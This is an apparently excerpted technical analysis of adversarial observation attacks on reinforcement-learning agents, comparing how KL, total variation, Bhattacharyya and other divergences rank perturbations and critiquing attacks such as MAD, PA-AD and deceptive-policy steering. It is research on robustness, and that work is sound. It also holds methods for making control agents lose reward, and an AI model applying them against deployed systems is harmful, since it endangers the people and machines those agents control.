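When an agent chooses among a few separate actions, the f-divergences are not all functions of a single distance. Suppose an agent playing a Pong-like game moves its paddle up with probability 0.90, keeps it still with probability 0.09 and moves it down with probability 0.01. Perturbation A changes these probabilities to 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01, so the agent keeps the paddle still much more often. Perturbation B changes them to 0.60, 0.09 and 0.31, so the agent often moves the paddle down, which it almost never did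 before.

| Measure | Perturbation A | Perturbation B | Ranked stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.463 | 0.331 | A |
| Total variation | 0.45 | 0.30 | A |
| Euclidean, between probabilities | 0.636 | 0.424 | A |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.133 | 0.119 | A |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.127 | 0.104 | A |
| Chi-squared, divided by perturbed probability | 0.825 | 0.440 | A |
| Reverse KL | 0.656 | 0.821 | B |
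| Chi-squared, divided by clean probability | 2.475 | 9.1 | B |

Perturbation A moves more probability in total, 0.45 compared with 0.30 for B. But A makes staying still only 6 times as likely as before, while B makes moving down 31 times as likely. How a measure ranks them depends on how fast it grows with this ratio.

To see this, let r be an action's perturbed probability divided by its clean probability. Each f-divergence is a sum over actions of the clean probability multiplied by a function of r:

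- forward KL: r − 1 − ln r
- reverse KL: r ln r − r + 1
- chi-squared, divided by clean probability: (r − 1)²
- total variation: ½|r − 1|

(For the two directions of KL, the terms without a logarithm cancel when summed over all actions. They are there to keep each action's contribution from being negative.)

Moving down has a clean probability of 0.01, a ninth of that of keeping still, so a measure gives the increase in moving down more weight than the increase in keeping still only if its function grows by a factor of more than 9 between r = 6 and r = 31. The factor is 13.3 for reverse KL and 36 for chi-squared, but 8.3 for forward KL and 6 for total variation. Under forward KL, the increase in keeping still contributes 0.289 and the increase in moving down contributes 0.266. The rest of A's lead comes from the usual action, moving up, whose probability A halves and B cuts by only a third.

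Without a tight budget, the two directions of KL also rank different attacks highest. Forward KL goes to infinity as the attack drives the probability of any action in the clean policy to zero, wherever that probability goes instead. If the clean policy gives every action some probability, reverse KL has a finite maximum, which an attacker reaches by putting all the probability on the action that the clean policy chooses least often. In the Pong-like example, that means always moving down, which gives a reverse KL of ln 100, or about 4.6. Which of these attacks does more damage depends on the action values.

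The gap between the two directions widens when the agent is nearly certain of its action. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and gives the alternative to its usual action a probability of one millionth, and an attack makes the two equally likely. Forward KL is about 0.69 and reverse KL about 6.2. If the alternative's original probability were one billionth, forward KL would hardly change, but reverse KL would rise to about 9.7. Reverse KL can therefore depend heavily on differences between tiny probabilities that have almost no effect on how the agent normally plays.

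*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) uses an f-divergence with this kind of asymmetry to restrain the attacker, not to measure the shift in the agent's actions. The divergence compares the attacker's distribution over false observations with a prior distribution, such as ordinary sensor noise. The paper uses the α-divergences, a family that contains both directions of KL, with a strongly negative α to make the attacker concentrate on the worst observation instead of spreading its attacks over several bad ones.

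All f-divergences agree on how to rank two attacks when one moves the action probabilities part of the way, in a straight line, towards the probabilities that the other reaches. Every f-divergence is at least as large for the attack that goes further, because f-divergences are convex in the perturbed distribution and zero at the clean one. They can disagree only when the attacks shift probability in different directions, as A and B do.

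Agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value, such as deep Q-networks (DQNs), have deterministic policies. Each f-divergence therefore has the same value for every change of action and gives an attacker no gradient to follow. The attacker has to use something smoother, such as the gap between the two highest action values or a probability distribution computed from the action values.

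### Small perturbations

The disagreements between most f-divergences disappear when the attack barely changes the action probabilities. Write the perturbed probability of an action as P(a) + η(a), where the changes η(a) are small and sum to zero. Expanding a smooth f around 1 gives

D_f(P ‖ Q̂) ≈ Σₐ [ −f′(1) η(a) + ½ f″(1) η(a)² / P(a) ] = ½ f″(1) Σₐ η(a)² / P(a)

The first-order term vanishes because the changes sum to zero. The choice of f therefore affects only the constant in front. For either direction of KL, f″(1) = 1, so the divergence is half the sum on the right. Both versions of chi-squared have f″(1) = 2, so they equal the sum. Squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon have f″(1) = ¼, so they are an eighth of it.

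Now let the attacker change the observation by a small vector r. Each probability changes by approximately the product of r and its gradient, so the sum becomes a quadratic form:

Σₐ η(a)² / P(a) ≈ rᵀ F r, where F = Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ

F is the *Fisher information matrix* of the policy with respect to the observation, the same matrix H that *Virtual Adversarial Training* uses to find the direction in which KL rises fastest. All the smooth f-divergences share this matrix, so to a first approximation the same small perturbation is the most damaging under each of them, whichever norm limits its size. An attack that starts from a slightly noisy copy of the observation will usually take the same first signed step with any of them. Later steps can differ once the probabilities have moved further.

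Suppose each attack in the Pong-like example goes only 1% of the way towards A or B. Forward KL is then about 0.00012 for the step towards A and 0.00038 for the step towards B, so it ranks B as stronger, as reverse KL and chi-squared do. The two steps have equal forward KL at about 41% of the way, and beyond that forward KL ranks A as stronger. The small-perturbation result therefore cannot be relied on for attacks that shift the probabilities as much as A and B do, even though their forward KL is below 0.5.

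Total variation is an exception because its f, ½|t − 1|, has a kink at t = 1 and so no second derivative there. It grows linearly with the perturbation, not quadratically. In the example, it is 0.0045 for the step towards A and 0.0030 for the step towards B, so it ranks A as stronger at every scale. Total variation is an f-divergence, but *On the Second-Order Asymptotics of the Hoeffding Test and Other Divergence Tests* (2024), a paper on statistical testing, defines a divergence in a way that excludes it.

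For a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance, total variation still gives the same ranking as KL, because both depend on d alone. For small d, total variation is approximately d/√(2π), or about 0.4d. A theorem for DDPG by Zhang and colleagues has twice this slope, which corresponds to defining total variation as the sum of absolute differences without the factor of ½.

KL and Euclidean distance can rank attacks differently even when the perturbations are small. If J is the matrix that converts a small change r in the observation into a change in the mean torque, then KL is approximately ½ rᵀJᵀΣ⁻¹Jr, while the squared Euclidean distance between the means is approximately rᵀJᵀJr. The factor Σ⁻¹ remains however small r is. For discrete actions, the squared Euclidean distance between the probabilities is Σₐ η(a)², without the division by P(a), so it always agrees with the f-divergences only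 if the clean policy gives every action the same probability. *On the Second-Order Asymptotics* makes the same distinction more generally, classing f-divergences as *invariant* and a weighted squared distance as non-invariant unless the weights are a constant multiple of the matrix that the invariant divergences share.

The Fisher matrix can also define a distance for large changes. The *Fisher-Rao distance* is the length of the shortest path between two distributions, where Fisher information sets the length of each small step. *A numerical approximation method for the Fisher-Rao distance between multivariate normal distributions* (2023) shows that, for Gaussians with the same covariance, this distance also increases with the Mahalanobis distance. The best perturbation against a fixed-width policy would therefore be the same under the Fisher-Rao distance as under KL.

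### Saturation and gradients

Even when two measures have the same maximiser, one can be easier to maximise than the other. Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon all level off, or *saturate*, once the clean and perturbed policies barely overlap. Total variation and squared Hellinger have an upper limit of 1, and Jensen-Shannon has one of ln 2, or about 0.69.

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance, the slope of each measure with respect to d shows how strong the effect is.

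| Measure | Slope at d = 1 | Slope at d = 6 | Slope at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.22 | 0.017 | 0.000009 |
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 |

The Bhattacharyya distance and squared Hellinger contain the same information, but the logarithm in the Bhattacharyya distance prevents saturation. Chi-squared, by contrast, grows so fast that it overflows 32-bit floating-point arithmetic when d is about 9.4, where KL is only about 44.

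Whether saturation weakens an attack depends on the optimiser. If each step is proportional to the gradient, saturation makes the steps tiny and the search stalls. Duan and colleagues' signed steps stay the same size however small the gradient is, so saturation doesn't slow them until rounding errors become significant. In 32-bit arithmetic, total variation rounds to exactly 1 when d is above about 11, so stronger and weaker perturbations get the same value. In MAD, if the gradient is much smaller than the added noise, the noise determines the direction of each step and the attack moves at random. Replacing KL with total variation in MAD could therefore weaken the attack without changing its best possible perturbation.

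Discrete policies usually compute their probabilities with a *softmax* function, which converts one score per action into probabilities that sum to 1. The gradient of forward KL with respect to an action's perturbed score is Q̂(a) − P(a), the change in that action's probability. This gradient is small near the clean observation and stays large when the two distributions are far apart. The gradients of reverse KL and total variation with respect to the scores both shrink to zero as the perturbed policy becomes certain of one action that the clean policy rarely chose. Forward KL therefore gives an attacker a usable gradient at the scores even after the agent has switched to a different action with near certainty, although that gradient can still shrink during backpropagation through the rest of the network to the observation.

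## When the largest divergence gives the lowest reward

KL and the other f-divergences compare two sets of action probabilities, but the reward an agent loses to an attack also depends on how good each action is. If a policy's probabilities reflect its action values in one particular way, an attacker can use the probabilities alone to find the observation that reduces reward the most. Even then, the attacker usually has to maximise something other than the forward KL used in the MAD attack. For other policies, the attack with the largest divergence may barely reduce the agent's reward, or may even increase it.

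### Minimum reward for one step and for an episode

The simplest minimum-reward attack treats each step separately. In state s, the attacker looks for the permitted observation with the lowest expected action value:

minimise Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s, a) over ŝ in B(s)

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) defines the optimal perturbation this way. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier critic-guided attack mistakenly valued the action in the false state ŝ instead of the true state s, and their corrected version was more successful.

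Q assumes that the agent sees true observations from the next step onwards, so this attack is exactly right for an attacker who can strike only once. An attacker who can alter every observation needs the action value under continued attack, Q̃:

Q̃(s, a) = Σ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

The sum is over next states s′, p(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and R is the reward. Ṽ is the value under the strongest adversary, which at each step minimises the same sum as the one-step attack but with Q̃ in place of Q. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding this adversary is the same problem as finding the best policy in an ordinary decision process, where the action is the false observation and the reward is minus the agent's.

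This equivalence gives the one-step attack two guarantees that maximising a divergence lacks. The attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, so the attack never raises the expected action value in any state. By the policy improvement theorem, using the attack in every state therefore can't raise the agent's total reward over an episode. An attacker who repeatedly recalculates Q with the current attack in place, then attacks again using the new Q, will also reach the optimal adversary, at least in a finite problem.

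### Policies that are a softmax of their action values

The one-step attack requires Q, which an attacker often doesn't have. Wang proves that the attacker can do without it if the policy is a softmax of its own action values:

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s, a)/μ ) / Z

Here μ is a positive number that may differ between states, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. When μ is small, the agent nearly always takes the best action.

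For a single state, write π(a) for the clean probabilities and π′(a) for the perturbed ones. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = μ log π(a) + μ log Z. The expected action value under attack is then

Σₐ π′(a) Q(s, a) = μ Σₐ π′(a) log π(a) + μ log Z

The attacker can't change μ or Z, so minimising the left side is the same as maximising −Σₐ π′(a) log π(a), the *cross-entropy* of the two policies. Adding and subtracting Σₐ π′(a) log π′(a) splits it into two parts:

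−Σₐ π′(a) log π(a) = KL(π′ ‖ π) + H(π′)

The first part is reverse KL. The second, H(π′) = −Σₐ π′(a) log π′(a), is the *entropy* of the perturbed policy, which measures how random its actions are. (The pseudocode in Wang's paper has the opposite sign to the theorem and would push the agent towards actions it already prefers. This must be a misprint.)

The same algebra gives the exact one-step loss:

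V(s) − Σₐ π′(a) Q(s, a) = μ [ KL(π′ ‖ π) + H(π′) − H(π) ]

The entropy terms matter because a divergence is positive whichever way the probabilities move. Suppose the agent takes its better action with probability 0.6 and its worse one with probability 0.4. One perturbation raises the probability of the better action to 0.9, and another lowers it to 0.4. Forward KL is 0.311 for the first perturbation and 0.081 for the second, and reverse KL is 0.226 and 0.081, so both rank the first as stronger. But the first perturbation helps the agent by making it take the better action more often. The formula gives a gain of 0.122μ for the first perturbation and a loss of 0.081μ for the second.

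Forward KL can also be larger for the less harmful of two harmful perturbations. In the Pong-like example, perturbation A changes the probabilities of up, still and down from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01, while perturbation B changes them to 0.60, 0.09 and 0.31. If this policy is a softmax of its action values, the agent loses 1.04μ under A and 1.35μ under B. Forward KL is larger for A, so maximizing it, as MAD does, selects A over the more harmful B even though Wang's assumption holds.

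Cross-entropy is also easier to maximise than KL at the start of the search. Its gradient at the true observation equals the gradient of the policy's entropy, which is usually not zero. The attack therefore needs no added noise to start, and its first steps make the agent less certain.

An attack can't change the entropy of a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance, so cross-entropy is KL plus a constant. Forward and reverse KL are also equal. If such a policy also satisfies the softmax relation, the MAD objective is exactly the one-step minimum-reward objective. The relation would require the value of a torque to fall in proportion to its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean torque, equally in opposite directions.

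### How well real agents fit the assumption

Wang states the theorem for an optimal policy, but the proof adds the condition that the policy's entropy must be at least some fixed amount in every state. The best policy under that condition is a softmax, which an ordinary optimal policy need not be. In the earlier example of two equally rewarding buttons, the agent's 99-to-1 preference is optimal, but a softmax would press each button half the time. Swapping the two probabilities raises the cross-entropy from 0.06 to 4.56 without changing the agent's reward.

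Wang tested the attack on agents playing three Atari games but didn't measure whether the agents' action probabilities followed the softmax relation. There is reason to doubt that they did, because an agent that almost never takes either of two bad actions loses little reward if it ranks them in the wrong order, so training does little to correct the mistake. Cross-entropy gives those rare actions the most weight, since −log π is 13.8 for an action with a probability of one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion.

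Soft actor-critic comes closer to satisfying the assumption, because its training pulls the policy towards a softmax of the critic's values. However, those values include a bonus for acting randomly in later steps, and the usual Gaussian policy can only approximate the softmax.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gets action probabilities from a deep Q-network by applying a softmax to the network's action values and treating the result as the policy. This makes the assumption true by construction for the network's estimates, but not necessarily for the true action values. The attacker is also using a critic after all, since the network that supplies the probabilities also estimates Q. The agent always plays its top action, so a perturbation that lowers the softmax average without changing the top action has no effect on the game.

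Zhang and colleagues' PPO agents offer an indirect test for robot control, because they have Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance. If those policies satisfied the softmax relation, no attack could cause a larger one-step loss than a perfectly optimised MAD. On Walker2d, however, MAD barely reduced the agent's reward, while an attack that used a learned estimate of Q cut it by about four fifths. The rewards cover whole episodes and MAD may not have found the largest KL, so this doesn't cleanly refute the relation, but the gap is big enough to suggest that this agent's action values don't have the shape the relation requires. That would be unsurprising for a walker, since a torque error in one direction may make it fall while an equal error in the other does little harm.

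### The same shifts with different action values

Perturbations A and B show what can happen when the action values don't follow from the probabilities. The table gives the agent's expected action value under the same three policies in two tasks.

| Action values (up, still, down) | No attack | Perturbation A | Perturbation B | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 9.81 | 9.36 | 6.81 | B |
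| 10, 0, 9 | 9.09 | 4.59 | 8.79 | A |

In the first task, keeping the paddle still is nearly as good as moving it up, so the agent loses only 0.45 under A but 3 under B. In the second task, moving down is nearly as good as moving up, so the agent loses 4.5 under A and 0.3 under B.

The probabilities are the same in both tasks but the stronger attack is different, so no divergence or other formula that uses only these probabilities can rank the attacks correctly in both. Forward KL and total variation rank A as stronger in both tasks, which is right only for the second, while reverse KL and Wang's cross-entropy rank B as stronger, which is right only for the first.

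To choose correctly, the attacker needs to know which actions the probability moves between. A moves 0.45 from up to still, and B moves 0.30 from up to down. B is therefore worse for the agent whenever the gap in value between up and down is more than 1.5 times the gap between up and still. If the clean policy were a softmax of its action values, the first gap would be 1.95 times the second, which is why cross-entropy favours B.

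The one-step loss can never exceed the total variation times the gap between the best and worst action values. In both tasks this limit is 4.5 for A and 3 for B. A reaches its limit in the second task and B in the first, because in those cases each moves probability from the best action to the worst.

When there are only two actions, the one-step loss is proportional to the fall in the better action's probability, and every f-divergence correctly ranks the perturbations that lower it. The attacker only needs to know which action is better. Over several steps, though, which action is better can depend on what the attacker will do later.

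### Why one-step attacks can miss the worst outcome

Sun and colleagues set a strict standard for an attack's objective. For any task, policy and budget, every solution of the objective must also minimise the agent's total reward. They prove that four common one-step objectives fail this standard:

- minimising the probability of the best action, as Huang and colleagues did
- maximising the probability of the worst action
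- minimising the expected action value
- maximising the difference between the clean and perturbed policies, as MAD does

Sun and colleagues' main counterexample has two decisions. The agent first chooses whether to leave with a fixed reward or enter a second state, where it chooses between a high reward and a low one. They use symbols for the rewards and probabilities, but the numbers here satisfy their conditions, after correcting a misprint in one condition. The reward for leaving is 6, and the two rewards in the second state are 10 and 0. The agent enters the second state with probability 0.7 and then chooses the reward of 10 with probability 0.7. The attacker can raise or lower each probability by up to 0.2, and there is no discounting.

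Without an attack, the second state is worth 7, so entering it is better than leaving. If the adversary also attacks in the second state, entering is worth only 5. The optimal adversary therefore encourages the agent to enter, then makes the agent less likely to take the reward of 10.

| Attack | Probability of entering | Probability of taking the 10 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
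| Minimise the best action's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Minimise expected action value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Maximise forward or reverse KL | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Optimal adversary | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.1 |

The attack on expected action value uses the clean Q, which is 7 for entering and 6 for leaving. It therefore pushes the agent out of the trap. If the attacker recalculates Q with that attack in place, entering is worth 5, and a second round finds the optimal adversary.

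Moving a probability from 0.7 to 0.9 gives a forward KL of 0.154, but moving it to 0.5 gives only 0.082. An attacker who maximises KL therefore makes the agent more confident in both states, which raises its expected reward from 6.7 without an attack to 8.7.

Sun and colleagues' proof for MAD assumes that moving a probability up or down by the same amount counts as an equal change. This is true for total variation, which therefore has the same value for the optimal attack and the one that helps the agent. For KL, it is true only when the clean probability is 0.5. Their conclusion still holds for KL, as the table shows, but for a different reason.

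Maximising the probability of the worst action can fail in two ways. If the attacker uses the clean policy's Q to decide which action is worst, leaving looks worse than entering, and the attack makes the same mistake as before. Using the action values of the worst possible policy instead solves this example, but Sun and colleagues show that this version can fail even in a single decision with three actions. Suppose the actions are worth 10, 5 and 0. Raising the probability of the worst action by 0.1 lowers the agent's expected reward by 1 if that probability comes from the best action, but only by 0.5 if it comes from the middle one. Both attacks score the same under this objective.

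Large shifts in the agent's action probabilities are still useful to an attacker who knows which direction is harmful. When the probabilities in one state move along a straight line, the agent's value either never rises or never falls. An attacker that has found a harmful direction therefore does best to shift as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that some optimal adversary always makes the largest possible shift in its chosen direction. Their theorem overlooks the case where every permitted shift in a state helps the agent, in which the attacker should leave the observation unchanged. Their trained adversary, PA-AD, learns the direction from the agent's rewards and then searches for the largest shift in that direction.

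Every f-divergence also grows along such a line, so any of them can measure how far to push, but none can determine the direction.

### Steering the agent towards a harmful policy

Another way to find a harmful direction is to train a second policy to do badly and push the agent towards it. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this in two stages:

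1. Train a *deceptive policy*, π⁻, on the same task with the sign of the reward flipped, so that it learns to earn as little as possible.
2. At each step, search for the permitted observation that minimises KL( π(·|ŝ) ‖ π⁻(·|s) ).

Qiaoben and colleagues motivate the method with a small grid world. The routes to a reward of +1 and a penalty of −1 both go through one particular square, where the agent has to move to the right. An attack that makes the agent less likely to move right there keeps it away from the penalty as well as the reward. In a second grid, they show that choosing when to attack doesn't always solve this problem, because the attacker still doesn't choose where the agent goes.

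Here the attacker minimises KL to a harmful policy, π⁻, instead of maximising KL from the clean policy as in MAD. This has a better theoretical basis because if the attacked agent behaves almost exactly like π⁻ in every state, its reward must be close to the minimum.

Qiaoben and colleagues prove a bound of this kind that also holds when the deceptive policy is not quite the worst possible. But the KL term in their bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², so the bound is as loose as the one behind MAD, and a small perturbation budget may not allow a close enough match to the deceptive policy.

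In the two-decision example, the worst policy enters the second state and takes the 0. Steering towards this policy raises the probability of entering to 0.9 and lowers the probability of taking the 10 to 0.5, which is the optimal attack. If the attacker can move each probability by only 0.05, the second state is worth 6.5 even under attack, which is more than the 6 for leaving. Steering is then the weaker attack, because it leaves the agent with an expected reward of 6.375, compared with 6.325 for minimising the clean Q. The two strategies are equally effective when the attacker can move each probability by 0.1.

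Qiaoben and colleagues call earlier critic-guided attacks *pessimistic* about the attacker's power, because they value actions as if the agent will later behave normally. They call the deceptive-policy attack *optimistic*, because it values actions as if the agent will later behave as badly as possible. The correct action value, Q̃, lies between these two estimates. It is close to the clean Q when the budget is small and moves towards the worst-case value as the budget grows.

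In their experiments, Qiaoben and colleagues add the entropy of the attacked policy to KL. The sum is the cross-entropy −Σₐ π′(a) log π⁻(a), by the identity in Wang's theorem. Qiaoben and colleagues therefore minimise cross-entropy with a harmful policy, whereas Wang maximises it with the clean policy. Minimising this sum would favour a more concentrated attacked policy, although they say the entropy term makes the policy smoother. Their code may subtract the entropy instead.

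The table gives their results for PPO agents controlling four simulated robots, as average rewards over 50 episodes. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.07 for Hopper and 0.15 for the others. The critic-guided attack uses its own learned estimate of Q.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,290 | 4,491 | 7,102 | 5,861 |
| MAD | 1,869 | 902 | 1,799 | 1,648 |
| Critic-guided | 2,808 | 1,299 | 339 | 413 |
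| Trained adversary | 637 | 880 | −658 | −493 |
| Deceptive policy | 112 | −30 | −315 | −841 |

The deceptive-policy attack and MAD both search for an observation by following the gradient of a KL divergence. They differ mainly in the policy they compare the agent with, and using the harmful, deceptive policy led to a far lower reward on all four robots. The comparison isn't entirely fair to MAD, which needs only the agent's policy, whereas training a deceptive policy requires access to the environment and its rewards. Qiaoben and colleagues report, though, that 1,000 training steps were enough for these robots.

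On Hopper and Walker2d, MAD was also more harmful than the critic-guided attack. The Walker2d result reverses the order that Zhang and colleagues found with a budget of 0.05. The agents may have differed, so the larger budget may not be the only reason. Still, MAD's weak result in the earlier experiment doesn't mean large action shifts are always harmless to Walker2d.

The deceptive policy had less of an advantage on Atari games. With ten gradient steps per attack, it reduced the average Space Invaders score of deep Q-networks to 0, compared with 190 for MAD and 96 for a critic-guided attack. Against PPO agents on the same game, the average score was 166 under the deceptive policy and 172 under MAD, a difference too small to mean much over five episodes.

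## Experiments that change only the distance between action distributions

MAD and the deceptive-policy attack both use KL but compare the agent with different policies, so we can learn little about KL itself by comparing their results. Testing whether the choice of distance matters requires keeping the agent, budget and optimiser fixed and changing only the distance. Duan and colleagues did this in 2025 on one simulated car task and reported that the Bhattacharyya distance beat KL. Their explanation for this result doesn't fit the kind of policy they probably attacked.

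### Four distances on one car task

Duan and colleagues trained agents with trust region policy optimization (TRPO) to drive a simulated car in three navigation tasks. They then attacked the agents within a budget of 0.1, using 1,000 episodes in three runs. Their own attack maximises the Bhattacharyya distance between the clean and perturbed policies. For two of the tasks, the table compares the average reward under this attack with the lowest reward under any baseline attack.

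| Task | Bhattacharyya attack | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 19.97 ± 0.81 | 20.34 ± 1.31 |
| Button | 5.38 ± 0.31 | 6.55 ± 0.82 |

Duan and colleagues report a reward drop 22.03% larger than the best baseline's, averaged over the three tasks. The reward that remains, however, is about 2% lower than under the best baseline on Goal and 18% lower on Button.

If the margins in the table are standard deviations across the three runs, the difference on Goal is less than half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The difference on Button is about 2.3 standard errors, but with only three runs per attack, chance alone would produce a difference that big roughly one time in eight.

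The baselines also differ from the Bhattacharyya attack in more than the distance, so the ablation on Button is more useful. In that experiment, Duan and colleagues kept their own attack but replaced the Bhattacharyya distance with KL, Jensen-Shannon or 2-Wasserstein. They report that the Bhattacharyya distance gave the strongest attack at every number of gradient steps they tried, and they attribute its success to its sensitivity to subtle differences between policies.

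### Why the four attacks should nearly coincide

When an attack can't change the policy's covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is a quarter of KL, so an optimiser that uses only the signs of the gradient takes the same steps with either. The other two distances in the ablation are not very different. Let δ be the shift in the mean torques and J the matrix that converts a small change in the false observation into a change in those torques. The gradients with respect to the observation are then:

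- KL: JᵀΣ⁻¹δ
- Bhattacharyya: ¼ JᵀΣ⁻¹δ
- Jensen-Shannon: a positive multiple of JᵀΣ⁻¹δ
- 2-Wasserstein: Jᵀδ / ‖δ‖

The first three always have the same signs. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has no closed formula for Gaussians, so an experimenter has to approximate it. One shortcut replaces the mixture of the two policies with a Gaussian halfway between them, which gives d²/8, the same as the Bhattacharyya distance. Estimating the divergence from random samples instead would add noise to the gradient and could weaken the attack.

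The 2-Wasserstein gradient lacks the factor Σ⁻¹, so its signs can differ if the agent's torques have different spreads. For a car with two similar wheel motors, training may leave the spreads almost equal, and all four attacks would then take nearly the same steps.

Whether this applies to the experiment depends on how the agents computed their standard deviations. Duan and colleagues don't name their training software, but two public frameworks for safe reinforcement learning use standard deviations that are the same for every observation. In OmniSafe, the policy for TRPO and PPO computes the mean torques from the observation with a neural network, while the logarithm of each standard deviation is a separate learned number that starts at zero. SafePO's *Model* documentation describes the same design. SafePO's default network has two hidden layers of 64 units, the same size that Duan and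 colleagues used, although many other reinforcement learning programs use that size too.

The covariance was therefore probably fixed. If so, the greater sensitivity of the Bhattacharyya distance can't explain why it did better than KL.

### Other explanations for the gap

If the agents' spread did depend on the observation, the Bhattacharyya distance could have had a real advantage. For a single torque with clean standard deviation σ and perturbed standard deviation σ̂, it is

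B = δ² / [4(σ² + σ̂²)] + ½ ln[ (σ² + σ̂²) / (2σσ̂) ]

Suppose the torque has a standard deviation σ of 1 before any attack. One attack shifts the mean torque by 2 and leaves σ unchanged. Another shifts the mean by only 1 but halves σ.

| Attack | Forward KL | Bhattacharyya |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 2, same spread | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shift of 1, half the spread | 2.81 | 0.31 |

KL ranks the second attack as stronger because it divides the squared shift by the perturbed variance alone. The Bhattacharyya distance ranks the first attack as stronger because it divides by the sum of both variances, so narrowing the policy raises the distance much less. For a car, a large error in the average torque probably does more harm than a smaller one applied more consistently. If so, an attacker using the Bhattacharyya distance would choose the more harmful perturbation, though for a reason that has little to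 do with subtle differences.

Random starts are another possibility, since two searches with the same objective can end at different perturbations if they start from different noise. The results at different step counts also may not be independent. If every run attacked the same trained agent with the same random seeds, a 100-step search would begin with the same steps as a 50-step one, and a lucky start could help at every step count.

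Experiments on Atari agents by Wang (2022) show how much an attack's starting point can matter. Wang chose 50,000 states in each game, attacked each state from 50 random points within the budget, and computed the KL divergence between the resulting perturbed policies. For agents with ordinary training, the maximum divergence in a state was often large, even after training had converged. The effect may have been smaller in the car experiment, because Duan and colleagues' starting noise has a standard deviation of only 0.001, whereas Wang's starting points were spread over the whole permitted region.

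### What the KL baseline may have computed

Duan and colleagues' main comparison includes TPGD as a baseline, which also maximises KL by projected gradient ascent. TPGD comes from research on image classifiers, and the public PyTorch attack library Torchattacks includes a version of it. Duan and colleagues use the same step size (2/255) and starting noise (0.001) as the library. This is only circumstantial evidence that they used the library's code, but the code's details matter for anyone who applies it to a robot.

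The library's TPGD applies a softmax to the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs, then maximises the forward KL between the two resulting distributions. This is correct for a classifier or an agent that chooses among discrete actions, because the outputs are scores for separate options. For a robot with a Gaussian policy, the outputs are mean torques, and the softmax turns them into meaningless probabilities.

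Suppose a car has two wheel motors, each with a mean torque of 0.5 before any attack and a standard deviation of 0.5. One attack makes the car turn slightly, and another makes it reverse.

| Perturbed mean torques | KL between the Gaussian policies | KL after a softmax of the means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (slight turn) | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 (full reverse) | 4 | 0 |

A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so adding the same amount to both torques doesn't change its output. An attacker using this version could find perturbations that change the car's steering but would have no reason to look for ones that change its speed. If the robot had only one motor, the softmax would always give a probability of 1 and the attack would have no gradient.

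The library also clips every input to the range from 0 to 1 because it is designed for pixels. A robot's velocity reading of −0.8 would become 0, a change eight times the budget of 0.1. Clipping could make the baseline stronger or weaker than a fair version, depending on which readings it alters.

OmniSafe's policy returns a distribution object, not a list of scores, so the library's code wouldn't run on it unmodified. Anyone combining the two has to extract a vector from the policy or rewrite the loss. Extracting the mean torques would cause the softmax problem, but rewriting the loss with the Gaussian formula would avoid it. If Duan and colleagues' baseline used the softmax, its result is not evidence about KL between policies. The ablation could have the same flaw, but only if its KL version reused that loss.

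Wang and colleagues' 2026 version of MAD correctly uses a softmax for discrete policies and the closed form for Gaussian ones. But their pseudocode starts the search at the clean frame without adding noise. The gradient is zero there, so the search would return the frame unchanged if the pseudocode were followed exactly. MAD did change the walker's actions in their experiments, so something in the implementation must have moved the search off its starting point, perhaps rounding errors or randomness in the agent's internal model. This arbitrary start may partly explain the low KL that MAD reached in those experiments.

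### Large shifts that leave the action unchanged

An agent that samples its actions behaves differently after any shift in its action probabilities. Many agents instead always take the most probable action, so a shift affects them only if it makes a different action the most probable. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *Minimalistic Attacks* that an attacker who maximises the Euclidean distance between the action probabilities before and after the attack, or another norm of their difference, may never change which action is most probable.

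Suppose an agent's clean probabilities for three actions are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first perturbation below makes the agent much more certain of its usual action, and the second makes it slightly prefer another action.

| Measure | Perturbed to 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Perturbed to 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.534 | 0.085 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Forward KL | 0.607 | 0.008 |
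| Qu and colleagues' measure | −0.85 | 0.02 |
| Chosen action | unchanged | changed |

Qu and colleagues direct their criticism at norms, but as the table shows, it also applies to KL and total variation. All three distances rank the harmless perturbation as far stronger. The measure that Qu and colleagues propose as a replacement is the highest perturbed probability among the other actions minus the perturbed probability of the agent's usual action:

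D̃ = max over a ≠ a* of π(a|ŝ) − π(a*|ŝ)

Here a* is the action the agent would take without the attack. If D̃ is positive, some other action has become more probable than a*, which proves that the agent will choose differently. Minimising the probability of the best action, as Huang and colleagues did, does not guarantee this, because that probability can fall to 0.4 and still be the highest if the other two actions have probabilities of 0.3 each.

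A small distance is still informative for these agents. To change the chosen action, an attacker has to close the gap between the top two probabilities. Moving an amount of probability p from one action to another narrows this gap by at most 2p, so the total variation must be at least half the gap. In the example the gap is 0.1, so a perturbation with a total variation below 0.05 cannot change the chosen action.

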